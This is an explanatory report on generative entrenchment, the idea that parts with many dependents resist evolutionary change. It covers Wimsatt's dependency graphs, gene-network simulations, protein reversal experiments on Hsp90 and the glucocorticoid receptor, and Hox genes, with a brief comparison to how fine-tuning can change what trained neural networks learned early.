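# Generative entrenchment: why structures built early become hard to change, in embryos and in trained neural networks

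## What generative entrenchment is

A part of a system is generatively entrenched to the degree that other parts depend on it. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, introduced the term in the 1980s and claimed that the most entrenched parts should change least during evolution, because changing them disrupts everything that depends on them. He had embryos in mind, where each step of growth sets up the next, but he meant the claim to hold for any structure that grows by adding to what is already there. He applied it to technologies, sciences and the skills a person learns. Neural networks also acquire their abilities in some order. Anyone who wants to change how a trained model behaves therefore has reason to ask whether the abilities it acquired first have become hard to change, and if so, whether the reason is the same.

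A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Many of these products switch other genes on or off, so genes that act early in an embryo set the conditions under which other genes act later. Mutations are chance changes in DNA, and most of those with a noticeable effect are harmful. In natural selection, harmful mutations tend to disappear because the organisms that carry them leave fewer offspring, while helpful mutations tend to spread. If nearly every mutation that affects a part is harmful, the part will look much the same across many species, and biologists call it conserved.

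### Counting what lies downstream

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, define entrenchment with a directed graph, a diagram of points (nodes) connected by arrows. Each node stands for a part, a process or an event, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. A node's entrenchment is the number of other nodes you can reach from it by following the arrows through any number of steps.

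Take seven nodes and seven arrows: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D, D to E, D to F, and G to F.

| Node | Nodes within reach | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 |
| B | D, E, F | 3 |
| C | D, E, F | 3 |
| D | E, F | 2 |
| G | F | 1 |
| E | none | 0 |
| F | none | 0 |

D counts only once among the nodes downstream of A, although two routes lead from A to D. A and G are both at the start, since no arrow runs into them, but A has five nodes downstream and G has one.

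The count can overstate entrenchment. If D needs either B or C but not both, losing B changes nothing further down, so B's score of three is too high. Wimsatt and Schank make the same point about real organisms, in which duplicate parts and back-up routes lower entrenchment. So does modularity, the division of a system into blocks with few arrows between them. They deliberately left the measure loose. A plain count treats every effect as equally important, but other measures could weight the arrows. What matters is the number of true dependents, which are later features that work only, or work better, if an earlier one is in place. The graph shows which nodes might depend on A, but finding out which ones do requires removing A.

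Wimsatt and Schank illustrate generative entrenchment with a model gene network that has 20 genes and 20 connections. One path runs from gene 16 through 13, 19, 14, 17 and 5 to gene 3, with side branches along the way. Much of the network lies downstream of the first connection on this path, while the last connection, from 5 to 3, leads no further because no arrow leaves 3. They think it practically impossible to find an interesting network in which all nodes have equal influence. Wimsatt later added that small inequalities should grow, because each new feature that comes to depend on a part makes that part harder to change, and parts that rarely change are safer to depend on.

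### The developmental lock

Wimsatt developed this picture from an example in "The Architecture of Complexity", a 1962 article by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon used a safe's combination lock to show why a problem is easier when it can be solved in parts. The lock has ten wheels with ten positions each. If it is silent and opens only when all ten wheels are right, a safecracker faces ten billion combinations and needs, on average, five billion trials. If each wheel clicks faintly at its correct position, he needs about five trials per wheel, or fifty in all, which is a hundred million times fewer.

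In 1986 Wimsatt changed one rule to produce the "developmental lock," which he reprinted in his chapter for Love's *Conceptual Change in Biology* (2015). Its wheels still click, but the correct position of each wheel now depends on the current positions of all the wheels to its left, whether or not those are correct. Turning any wheel gives every wheel to its right a new, random correct position.

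Someone who works from left to right hardly notices the difference. He sets each wheel by its click, from wheel 1 to wheel 10, and no later step undoes an earlier one. Fifty trials are still enough. The difference matters when the lock is open and he wants to change a wheel. If he turns wheel 10, no other wheel is affected, because none stands to its right. If he turns wheel 7, wheels 8, 9 and 10 get new correct positions. Each has a one in ten chance of already being in the right place, so the chance that all three are is one in a thousand. If he turns wheel 1, the other nine wheels get new correct positions, and the chance that all nine are already in the right place is one in a billion, even if the new position of wheel 1 is itself a good one.

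The wheels stand for steps in an embryo's development, and an open lock stands for a working animal. A locksmith who had turned wheel 1 could reset the other nine one at a time by their clicks, in about forty-five trials. A mutant embryo with one altered early step cannot reset the later steps it inherited, and the chance that all nine fit the altered step is one in a billion. The model depends on this difference, because where some process can easily reset the later wheels, changing an early wheel causes only minor trouble.

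Wimsatt himself calls the lock "far too simple". Real development branches and runs in parallel, unlike the lock's single row of wheels, so he and Jeffrey Schank used a directed graph to represent it while keeping the lock's lesson.

### Why many dependents should mean little change

The same reasoning works without a lock. Suppose a part has n dependents, and a given change to the part leaves each one unharmed with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the change leaves all of them unharmed with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

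With p = 0.9, a change to a part with one dependent succeeds 90% of the time. With ten dependents it succeeds 35% of the time, and with fifty, 0.5% of the time. The lock is the case p = 0.1. Wimsatt and Schank state the general result that, in the simplest models, the chance that a modification is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of nodes downstream, while the chance of serious or lethal damage rises. Early steps in an embryo's development usually have more nodes downstream, so the argument would also account for von Baer's law, the observation that embryos of related animals start out alike and diverge as they grow.

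The formula is very sensitive to p. At p = 0.99, 61 percent of changes still succeed with fifty dependents, and it takes about five hundred to bring the figure below one percent. Small changes, which each dependent will probably tolerate, can therefore keep accumulating in a part where no large change could succeed. The formula is also unreliable when the dependents do not respond independently. If all fifty use the same property of the part, a change that leaves this property alone affects none of them, and the probability stays near p however large n becomes. Gene duplication makes this kind of change possible, because one copy keeps performing the original function while the other is free to vary. Wimsatt and the philosopher James Griesemer have identified six ways organisms escape entrenchment, and they found more in culture.

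Even where the assumptions hold, the conclusion is only probabilistic. If one mutant in two hundred succeeds, a population that produces thousands of mutants will probably still produce some that succeed. Wimsatt complains that population geneticists tended to treat improbable events as impossible.

### Four routes to the idea

Biologists approached this argument several times. By the 1910s geneticists had its main ingredient, pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. They documented pleiotropy thoroughly but, on Wimsatt's account in Love's volume, drew no conclusion about what would stay unchanged in evolution, because they were looking for the rare useful mutation and had no interest in things that stayed the same. B. I. Balinsky came close in the 1965 edition of his embryology textbook. He pointed out that a change in development can affect later stages but not earlier ones,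 and used this to explain why early features are conservative, but took it no further. In 1972 R. E. Dickerson compared the protein cytochrome c in 38 organisms. Some positions in its chain held the same amino acid in all of them, while others held any of nine, and the fixed positions were largely those that the protein's function constrained most. Much later, a comparison of 7,180 genes in fruit fly species found a widespread correlation between pleiotropy and conservation, which does not by itself show that one causes the other.

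Rupert Riedl, who studied the anatomy of marine animals, set out a full theory in a 1975 German book, where he called the load of dependents on a feature its "burden". Wimsatt retells Riedl's best example in a chapter of Laubichler and Maienschein's *From Embryology to Evo-Devo* (2007). As the limbs of land vertebrates evolved, their features became fixed in order from the trunk outwards, because the outer parts attach to the inner ones. By the time of the early mammals, the number of fingers could decrease but no longer increase. Whales never gained fingers, although their flippers might have benefited from more. They did gain extra bones within each finger, at the tip, where nothing further depended on the number.

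Few biologists took up Riedl's theory of burden. He wrote in the vocabulary of general systems theory after it had gone out of fashion, and his 1977 paper introducing the theory in English contained no biological examples. Wimsatt objects, more seriously, that burden should make animals more rigid than they are. He also thinks Riedl confused burden with canalization, development's tendency to reach the same result despite disturbance. A canalized embryo corrects the disturbance and develops normally, whereas under burden the damage spreads and selection removes the animal. Canalization can even reduce burden, because if a late stage comes out right whatever happened before it, less depends on the earlier steps and they become free to vary.

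Wallace Arthur, a population geneticist by training, published his version in 1982. He started from the family tree of cells in an embryo, in which a gene active in an early cell can affect all the cells that descend from it. Arthur and Wimsatt discovered each other at a congress in Sussex in June 1985, where they gave papers on the same topic on the same day. *From developmental constraint to evolvability* recounts that developmental constraint, the idea that the way bodies grow limits the forms evolution can produce, was then a focal point for biologists who wanted to bring embryos back into evolutionary theory.

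The argument is somewhat more plausible because so many people arrived at it, but their agreement does not amount to four separate tests. They were not wholly independent either, since Wimsatt taught Dickerson's article for years and believes that it shaped his thinking. Wimsatt and Arthur also responded differently to counterexamples. When biologists described animals whose early stages had changed a great deal, Arthur narrowed the claim, while Wimsatt kept it and looked for mechanisms that had lowered the entrenchment of those stages. Wimsatt's choice may be right, but if every early stage that changes is found, after the fact, to have had few dependents, no observation could count against the theory.

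### Early, innate and entrenched

Wimsatt first used the idea to rethink the word "innate". The ethologist Konrad Lorenz and the linguist Noam Chomsky had both emphasised innate factors in behaviour, which were often described as part of a genetic "blueprint". Wimsatt thought this description conflicted with what was known about development. He accepted the phenomena but proposed that what people call innate is what is deeply entrenched. If much else depends on a trait, nearly every healthy member of the species will have it, because those without it fare badly, and the trait will be hard to change. Such a trait need not come from the genes. Wimsatt and Schank's graphs include nodes for the environment, and as much can depend on a reliable feature of the surroundings as on any gene.

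Learned traits can also become entrenched. In *Articulating Babel* (2019), Wimsatt argues that people build complex skills in stages, with reading and mathematics as his main examples. The early stages have to become habitual before the later ones can use them. An adult who reads for a living acquired literacy entirely through training, but much of what that adult knows and does now depends on it. On Wimsatt's proposal, then, a learned trait can be as fixed as an inherited one, and a trait's origin is a poor guide to how hard it is to change.

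Philosophers have not settled on his replacement for innateness. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews proposals that equate innateness with genetic specification, invariance in development, canalization, or a disposition that the environment triggers. It finds shortcomings in each and also considers giving up the distinction. Entrenchment does not fully match the ordinary meaning of "innate" either. Beards appear late and almost nothing depends on them, yet hardly anyone would call a beard acquired. This mismatch matters less here because this report uses entrenchment only to predict what will resist change.

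Khalidi (2015) summarizes Wimsatt's account as saying that innate traits appear early in development and have a number of later traits dependent on them. But a part can appear early without having many dependents. Node G in the graph above is as early as A and has only one. Wimsatt and Schank give the extreme case of a pseudogene, a disabled copy of a gene, which is present from conception and in which a mutation may have no effect. Appearing early gives a part more time to gain dependents but doesn't guarantee that it will gain any.

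### From embryos to trained networks

An artificial neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the units after it. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a language model learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of data, for example to make it answer questions or decline dangerous requests. People often hope fine-tuning will change a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.

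The parallel with embryos starts from features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally. If a network first learns to represent one property and later learns to compute others from it, the later features depend on the earlier one, and a graph of these dependencies would look much like a graph of genes. However, a mutation alters one part and leaves the rest as it was, while gradient descent moves every weight at each step, so it can in principle adjust a feature and its dependents together. Early structures may therefore be easier to change in a network than in an embryo, but experiments are needed to determine how much easier.

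### Telling entrenchment from other kinds of persistence

Old, stable parts are easy to find in animals and neural networks, but showing that a part is stable because other parts depend on it requires answering three questions.

- **Does intervention show the dependence?** Somebody has to remove or alter the part and see what else fails. Wimsatt and Schank remark that developmental geneticists commonly infer a gene's causal importance from its conservation, and the reverse. As a working habit that is reasonable, but a researcher who has inferred the dependents from the stability cannot then use them to explain it.
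- **Does the feature outlast comparable ones with fewer dependents?** The best comparison is with features of the same age and kind, since otherwise age alone may account for the result.
- **Does the cost of changing it rise as dependents accumulate?** This is the most specific prediction of the three, and the hardest to check in evolution, where the accumulation took millions of years. In a network, researchers can save copies of the weights during training and try the same change on each.

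A part can persist for reasons other than entrenchment. It may have been essential from the beginning. The machinery that copies a cell's DNA was vital before anything more elaborate existed, and selection would have protected it even if nothing had ever been added. Such a part is hard to change from the start rather than becoming so over time. A part may also persist because it is still directly useful. If a language model's habit keeps lowering its error on the training text, gradient descent will maintain the habit whether or not any other feature uses it, and the habit should fade once the training data no longer favour it. Finally, the whole system may have become harder to change. Some networks show loss of plasticity, which means they generally become less able to learn anything new as training goes on. A feature with no dependents would then be about as hard to change as one with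 hundreds.

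## Two tests of the mechanism: simulated gene networks and a reconstructed protein

If nearly every change to a heavily used part does harm, selection should preserve that part. But selection can preserve only so much, because mutations keep damaging every part of an organism, and a population that loses too many damaged individuals in each generation dies out. In the late 1980s Schank and Wimsatt ran computer simulations to see whether parts with more dependents would still outlast the others. They started from a model by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had concluded that selection was too weak to preserve most of a large gene network.

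### Kauffman's circuits

Kauffman's population, as Wimsatt and Schank describe it, consists of 100 circuits, each with 20 genes joined by 20 directed connections. All the circuits begin as copies of one "ideal" circuit. A mutation detaches one end of a connection and attaches it to a random gene. Each of the 40 ends in a circuit mutates with probability 0.005 per generation, so a circuit mutates about once every five generations. Fitness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces, is 1 for a circuit that matches the ideal in every connection and falls by 0.05 for each mismatch.

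Random reattachment usually turns a good connection into a bad one and very rarely does the opposite, so mutation steadily reduces the number of good connections. After 1,000 generations, it had replaced about 45% of them and fitness had fallen by 45%. Any structure that needed more than a few particular connections was gone. Kauffman inferred that selection could not maintain a specific wiring diagram in a large network. The important properties of real gene networks would then be "generic", meaning that almost any random network with the same numbers of genes and connections would have them.

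Schank and Wimsatt objected to the equal penalties because the genes in a network hardly ever have equal influence. They reran the simulation, changing only the penalty for losing a connection, which now rose with the number of nodes downstream of it. Selection was no stronger overall than in Kauffman's version, and the circuits still lost about half of their good connections. But selection now protected the connections with many nodes downstream, so nearly all the losses fell on those with few. Even small differences in penalty were enough to produce this bias.

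### The larger model

Fitness runs from 0 to 1, and Kauffman had also assumed that the reductions in fitness from losing each connection add up to exactly 1. Under this assumption, if one mutation were lethal, reducing fitness by 1, every other mutation would have to be harmless. But real organisms can die in many ways, sometimes several at once. Wimsatt and Schank call the sum of all the possible reductions the exposure, and in their second model they let it exceed 1. A circuit whose accumulated reductions reached 1 had a fitness of 0 and left no offspring. This is a form of truncation selection, in which individuals on the wrong side of a threshold don't reproduce. Circuits with fitness above 0 reproduced in proportion to their fitness.

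The second model has 100 circuits with 100 genes and 100 connections each. The connections fall into five classes of 20, with penalties from 0.02 to 0.06, which add up to an exposure of 4. The mutation rate per arrow end is the same as Kauffman's, but each circuit has 200 ends and so averages one mutation per generation. Wimsatt and Schank averaged ten runs of 2,000 generations.

| Cost of losing one connection | Combined cost of the class | What happened to the class |
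|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.2 | fell at first, then rose nearly to fixation |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | fell at first, then rose nearly to fixation |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | hovered between 76% and 80% |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | declined throughout |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | declined throughout |

Fixation means that every member of the population has the connection. The circuits kept about 70% of their good connections, against 50 to 55% in Kauffman's much smaller circuits, but mean fitness fell to 10 or 11% of its starting value in the process. A real population with fitness this low would survive only if each member could produce ten or more offspring.

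The two classes had very different outcomes even though their fitness losses, 0.05 and 0.03, were similar. This is because each loss is a fixed amount, so it becomes a larger share of fitness as fitness falls. At the start, losing a connection that contributes 0.06 takes a circuit's fitness from 1 to 0.94, a disadvantage of 6%. For a circuit whose fitness has fallen to 0.10, the same loss is a disadvantage of 60%, and losing a connection that contributes 0.02 is a disadvantage of 20%.

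At first, mutation removed connections from all five classes at the same rate. Connections that contributed less to fitness had to become rarer before selection could balance mutation, so they kept disappearing after the most important ones had stabilized. Each of these losses slightly lowered the population's fitness, which made every other loss proportionally more harmful. After about 50 generations, selection on the two most important classes was strong enough to reverse their decline. Circuits that had kept these connections, or regained them by mutation, outbred the rest. The threshold strengthened the effect, because a circuit with a fitness of 0.05 cannot lose a connection that contributes 0.06 and still reproduce. Wimsatt and Schank call this the "last straw" principle.

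The security of a part therefore depends on the condition of the whole organism, including parts with which it never interacts. They showed this with a third set of circuits, which had the same exposure of 4 but 248 connections, of which 128 were worth only 0.00625 each and eight were worth 0.10 each. With so many low-value connections to lose, mean fitness fell to about 3%. Connections worth 0.0125 in these circuits survived better than connections worth 0.02 or 0.03 in the earlier ones. So even with an accurate count of a part's dependents, you could not tell how well selection protects it unless you also knew how close the organism was to the threshold.

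Even connections whose loss greatly reduced fitness sometimes disappeared. In one run with a population of ten, chance eliminated two of the eight most important connections within 100 generations, while the circuits still had fitness to spare. Mutation restored one after about 400 generations and the other after about 1,300. Wimsatt and Schank conclude that a major part is most likely to change in a small population living under unusually good conditions. They add that such events can be very rare by a geneticist's standards and still look fairly common in the fossil record.

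### What the simulations take for granted

In the first simulations, the program calculated each penalty from the graph. In the larger model, Wimsatt and Schank assigned the penalties directly and kept them constant throughout the run. Equal classes of 20 are unrealistic, since in random networks a few connections have many downstream effects and most have very few. But Wimsatt and Schank also tried more realistic distributions and found the same kinds of interaction between classes.

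The fixed penalties for losing a connection matter more. Losing one connection changes what lies downstream of the others, so in a real network the penalties would shift as the wiring changed. Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge that because they held the penalties constant, they cannot draw conclusions about how such networks change over time. The circuits also start out complete, and mutation can only damage or repair them, so nothing new ever comes to depend on a connection. The model cannot show penalties growing as dependents accumulate, because a connection with a penalty of 0.06 at the start keeps that penalty to the end.

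The simulation shows that selection keeps connections whose loss would do more harm and lets the others disappear, and that this difference in retention is larger than the difference in harm would suggest. The cause of the harm doesn't matter. A connection that was vital from the beginning, with nothing built on it, would behave exactly like one whose loss was harmful because many things depended on it.

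In *Supply-driven evolution*, Xue, Chindelevitch and Guichard (2023) present a more recent model with a different explanation for why old features persist. They list generative entrenchment among the large-scale patterns that they think population genetics has not yet explained, and propose that it results from bias in the supply of mutations. If mutation produces one form of a trait much more often than another, the common form has more chances to appear in a high-fitness organism. They argue that this can lock in innovations that make new kinds of organism possible. If they are right, some old features may persist even though changing them has not become more harmful.

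### Putting old amino acids back

To find out whether undoing a change becomes more harmful over time, you need something that has accumulated changes over a long period and whose past states you can still test. Proteins meet both conditions. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acid and folded into a shape that does some job in the cell. When a mutation replaces one amino acid with another and spreads through the population, biologists call the change a substitution. The effect of one mutation can depend on which others are present, which is called epistasis. A later substitution may therefore be harmless only because an earlier one is in place, and undoing the earlier one will then do damage that it would not have done at first.

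Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, looked for this in Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and that yeast needs to survive. They compared its sequence in 261 species of fungi, animals, amoebae and their relatives, and inferred the most probable sequences of their ancestors. In the section they focused on, which is 221 amino acids long, 72 sites changed between the common ancestor, which lived about a billion years ago, and modern baker's yeast, some more than once. Ancestors along this line had 98 amino acids at these sites that modern yeast no longer has there.

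They made 98 versions of the yeast protein, each with one of these old amino acids put back. Then they grew a mixture of yeast cells carrying the different versions and sequenced samples over 48 hours to see which versions became rarer. The rate of decline gives the selection coefficient, s. A value of −0.01 means a version loses about 1% per generation relative to the normal protein. In the published analysis, an estimated 92% of the reversions reduced fitness, with a confidence interval from 83 to 99%. Three other statistical methods gave figures between 54 and 95%. Most reversions did little harm, with a median s of −0.010, but two were severe, at −0.38 and −0.54.

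These results alone do not establish entrenchment, because the modern amino acids might be better than the old ones, or the old ones might clash with another part of a modern yeast cell. In either case, restoring many old amino acids at once should do at least as much harm as the sum of the harms from restoring each one separately. If the harm comes from mismatches between old and new parts of the same protein, restoring the old parts together should remove much of it. Starr and colleagues therefore rebuilt the whole section as it had been in two ancestors and put each version into yeast.

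| Ancestor | Sites that differ from yeast | Fitness expected from the single reversions | Fitness measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascomycota fungi, about 450 million years ago | 42 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Fungi, animals and amoebae, about a billion years ago | 60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

For the older ancestor, much of the fitness deficit remained. The researchers suspected site 378, which lies outside the section but touches it in the folded protein. When they also restored the old amino acid at that site, fitness rose to 0.96. The old amino acids in the section had been harmful mainly because the old amino acids around them were missing.

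Starr and colleagues call a substitution entrenched when reversing it would have been harmless at first but later substitutions have made it harmful. Wimsatt's use of the word is broader and refers to how much depends on a part.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, putting the amino acids that evolved later one at a time into the oldest ancestor's protein. Starr estimates that 48% did harm, 32% made no difference and 20% helped, although the confidence intervals are wide. Most would have helped if they were simply improvements, so many of them had needed earlier substitutions first. Biologists call such changes contingent. From both experiments, Starr estimates that 77% of the substitutions were contingent, entrenched or both. In 65% of the cases where the ancestor and yeast differ, the old amino acid was fitter than the new one in the old protein but less fit in the modern one. This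 reversal is the best evidence that going back became more harmful over time.

The dependents are known for the two severe cases. Restoring the old amino acid at site 23 of the yeast protein is very harmful, but the harm disappears if site 378 is restored too. The two sites touch, and together they position part of the protein's active site. Restoring site 7 is also very harmful, and restoring either site 13 or site 151 as well removes much of the damage. Each substitution had its own dependents, since restoring site 378 doesn't reduce the harm at site 7, and restoring site 13 or 151 doesn't reduce it at site 23. Entrenchment in a protein can end when its causes disappear. In a related lineage of fungi, site 7 has returned to its old state, and the sites that block the return in baker's yeast have changed there. Along the line to baker's yeast itself, 12 sites changed and later changed back.

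### How large the costs are

A median fitness loss of 1% per generation is large enough to matter in evolution, but the experiment magnified it. The researchers had cut the yeast's supply of Hsp90 to about 1% of normal, because the normal supply often hides a mutation's defects, as Jiang, Mishra and colleagues found in *Latent Effects of Hsp90 Mutants Revealed at Reduced Expression Levels* (2013). Starr and colleagues estimate that at the normal supply a selection coefficient of −0.01 would shrink to about −0.000005. Selection could still act on a difference that small in enormous microbial populations, but in a species with a few thousand breeding individuals chance would outweigh it.

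A survey of natural variation supports the view that most of these fitness losses are small. *Comprehensive fitness maps of Hsp90 show widespread environmental dependence* covers 1,750 amino acid differences among 267 Hsp90 sequences from across the eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The great majority of these differences, when placed in yeast, allowed roughly normal growth in every condition tested. The two sets of results are compatible because a loss of 0.01 is close to normal on a scale where a useless protein scores −1. Together they show that many substitutions in Hsp90 are entrenched, most of them only weakly.

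### Whether the cost keeps rising

The Hsp90 experiment compares two moments about a billion years apart. It shows that reversing a substitution became more harmful in between, but not whether the harm rose steadily with each new substitution or jumped once and then stayed level. Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014), in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, tracked the whole process in a simulation of a bacterial protein with 238 amino acids. They used a structural model to estimate each mutant's stability. Fitness was highest at the natural protein's stability and lower for proteins that were more or less stable. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 50 substitutions each.

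Like the circuits, the protein evolved under selection to stay as it was. The difference is that Shah and colleagues recomputed the cost of each reversal as the sequence changed. Let C<sub>i</sub>(t) be the cost of undoing substitution i at time t:

C<sub>i</sub>(t) = log(fitness at time t) − log(fitness at time t with substitution i undone)

Entrenchment by a later time j is the increase in this cost since the substitution occurred:

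E = C<sub>i</sub>(j) − C<sub>i</sub>(i)

If undoing a substitution would have lowered fitness by 0.0001 when it first spread, and would lower fitness by 0.002 twenty substitutions later, E is 0.0019 and the substitution has become entrenched. A negative E would mean that the substitution had become easier to undo.

E was positive for about 81% of the pairs of earlier and later substitutions. Most substitutions made almost no difference to fitness when they spread, yet undoing them later was typically quite harmful. But when Shah and colleagues fitted a trend over time for each substitution, the harm from undoing it tended to increase for only 60% of them. If the harm were as likely to fall as to rise, the figure would be 50%. They call the tendency modest, though it is statistically very clear. Both percentages make sense if much of the harm arises soon after a substitution and then fluctuates.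 Another of their results is consistent with this explanation. For about 40% of consecutive pairs of substitutions, the order that occurred was more than fifty times as likely as the reverse order, so the next substitution often depended on the one before it.

Both percentages depend on a simplified model of what a protein needs. Shah and colleagues checked one assumption by removing the penalty for being too stable, after which 71% of substitutions were entrenched and 60% increasingly so. The pattern reversed when they moved the best stability away from the protein's starting value and let only beneficial mutations spread. Earlier substitutions then became easier to undo as later ones accumulated, because the benefits of successive substitutions overlap under those conditions and each one matters less once others provide part of the same benefit.

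Their paper cites Wimsatt and Riedl among the earlier sources for entrenchment, and its results most closely match the prediction that a feature becomes harder to change as more features depend on it. The match is partial because the simulation counts all later substitutions, not only those that depend on the one being undone. The paper also shows that building on a feature can make it easier to remove, if the later additions can take over its function.

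### A receptor that could not go back

An earlier experiment on a hormone receptor identified in more detail what depended on a substitution. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, reconstructed two ancestral versions of the protein through which vertebrates respond to the stress hormone cortisol. The older version responded to several hormones, while the younger one, from 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol. The two differ by 37 amino acid changes, seven of which are enough to make the older receptor behave like the younger one.

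Reversing the same seven changes in the younger receptor should therefore have restored the old behaviour. Instead, the resulting receptor did not respond even to very high doses of hormone. Bridgham and colleagues traced the failure to five other substitutions. Two of the original seven had shifted a coil of the protein, known as helix 7, to a new position. With the helix there, the five later substitutions slightly improved the receptor or made no difference. With the helix back in its old position, they either collided with their surroundings or failed to hold it steady. When the researchers reversed these five as well, the receptor again responded to all three hormones they tested, almost as sensitively as the older version.

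A population could hardly repeat this in nature, because selection favours only steps that help immediately, and neither route begins with one. Reversing the five substitutions first does not restore the old function and usually damages the receptor. Starting instead with the two that moved the helix destroys the receptor. The same five also greatly weakened the older receptor when the researchers introduced them before the helix had moved, so they most likely evolved afterwards. The experiments therefore show both that the five depend on the helix's new position and that moving the helix back while they are in place harms the receptor.

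Bridgham and colleagues predicted that other proteins would follow the same rule if the change in function had involved several interacting parts, while simple changes should remain easy to reverse. *Evolution towards simplicity in bacterial small heat shock protein system*, a later study, traces a bacterial protein's new ability to two substitutions, neither of which had any effect alone. Reversing both in the later protein removed the ability. This shows that the two substitutions depend on each other, but it is weak evidence that the change was easy to reverse, because the earlier protein simply lacked the ability and there are usually many ways to break a working protein. Epistasis also occurs in proteins outside these reversal experiments. *An experimental assay of the interactions of amino acids from orthologous sequences* tested combinations of amino acids that different living species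 have at the same sites of a protein called His3, and found that a substantial proportion of the combinations worked poorly.

### From a protein to a body

These experiments answer the first of the three questions about entrenchment better than most studies of whole animals. Researchers changed one site and saw damage, then changed a second site and saw the damage disappear. The experiments also show harm that was absent at first and appeared later, which distinguishes an entrenched part from one that was essential all along.

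A protein is a poorer test of whether the number of dependents matters. Wimsatt's claim is about parts with very different numbers of dependents, but Starr and colleagues found that each substitution interacted with only one or a few other sites, which leaves little variation to compare. They describe the history of Hsp90 as a daisy chain, in which one substitution permits a second, the second permits a third, and each new substitution makes the one before it hard to undo. Every substitution in such a chain can be hard to undo even if few others depend on it directly.

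Damage also spreads differently in a protein than in an embryo. If the first step in an embryo fails, the second may not happen at all, and then neither does the third. Undoing one substitution in a protein leaves the later ones in place, because each has its own position in the DNA. The substitution that depended directly on the reversed one may now fit badly, but it is still there for the next one that depends on it. Counting everything downstream, as Wimsatt and Schank do with their graphs, would therefore probably exaggerate what a single reversal disturbs in a protein. For the same reason, a substitution is "early" only in the sense that it happened long ago, whereas an early stage of an embryo comes first each time an animal develops.

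The reconstructed ancestral sections of Hsp90 worked almost perfectly in modern yeast, so little outside the protein had come to depend on their exact sequence over that long history. Replacing the entire protein can have wider effects. In *Heterologous Hsp90 promotes phenotypic diversity through network evolution*, Koubkova-Yu, Chao and Leu (2018) gave baker's yeast the Hsp90 of a salt-tolerant yeast; the two lineages separated about 270 million years ago. The cells grew better in very salty conditions and worse in others. Hsp90 has even wider effects in an animal, because many developmental processes use it. *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* reviews fruit fly experiments in which some Hsp90 mutations are lethal when a fly inherits two copies. Flies descended from Hsp90 mutants can develop abnormally, and which part of the body is affected depends on the rest of their genes.

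## Hox genes and the seven neck vertebrae of mammals

Almost all mammals, including mice, people and giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals*, contrast the giraffe's stiff neck with the swan's, which has 22 to 25 vertebrae and bends far more easily. The number of neck vertebrae also varies among reptiles, and mammals vary in the number of vertebrae further down the back. The genes that set the number in the neck act early in the embryo and affect many tissues at once. They therefore allow a test that Hsp90 could not provide, because each substitution in Hsp90 interacted with only one or a few others.

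### What Hox genes do

Hox genes determine which structures develop at each position between head and tail. They encode proteins that switch other genes on or off. Early in a vertebrate embryo, blocks of tissue called somites form one after another along the back, starting near the head, and later give rise to the vertebrae and ribs. The combination of Hox genes active in a somite determines whether it produces a neck vertebra, a chest vertebra with ribs, or one from lower in the spine.

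Hox genes typically sit in a row on a chromosome, in the same order as the body regions they affect. Genes at one end become active first and nearest the head, and genes at the other end become active later and further back. Mammals have four of these rows, all descended from a single row of 13 genes. According to the University of Utah's *why we lack spare ribs*, genes in matching positions overlap in what they do, so researchers must disable every gene in a group to see what the group does. *The Hox code* (2007) describes that when researchers disabled all three Hox6 genes in mice, the first chest vertebra developed almost exactly like the last neck vertebra. Without the three Hox5 genes, the first chest vertebra grew incomplete ribs.

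A homeotic transformation is the change of one body part into the likeness of another. In the best-known example, mutations in one Hox gene make fruit flies grow legs where their antennae should be. Flies and mice inherited Hox genes from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, and nearly all animals have some version of them. Some have since taken on different jobs, though, such as the fly gene bicoid, which descends from a Hox gene.

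Conserved Hox genes do not by themselves explain why mammals have kept seven neck vertebrae. The gene Hoxc6 becomes active at the first chest vertebra in mice (7 neck vertebrae), turtles (8), crocodiles (9), chickens (14) and geese (17). This boundary has moved during evolution in most of these animals but has stayed in place in mammals.

### Selection against side effects

In *Why do almost all mammals have seven cervical vertebrae?* (1999), the evolutionary biologist Frietson Galis proposed that the number is conserved because of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Hox genes also help to build the nervous system and control how cells multiply, so a mutation that moves the neck boundary will tend to disturb these processes too. Selection removes the mutation because of these side effects, even if the new neck would have worked.

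Galis drew her evidence from medical studies of the cervical rib, a rib on the seventh neck vertebra. It forms when that vertebra develops partly or completely as a chest vertebra. Cervical ribs seemed to be more common in children with certain cancers that arise from embryonic tissue. Galis estimated that the mutations causing cervical ribs carry a selective disadvantage of at least 12%. In the veterinary literature, cancer rates seemed to be lower in birds and reptiles, which vary in their number of neck vertebrae.

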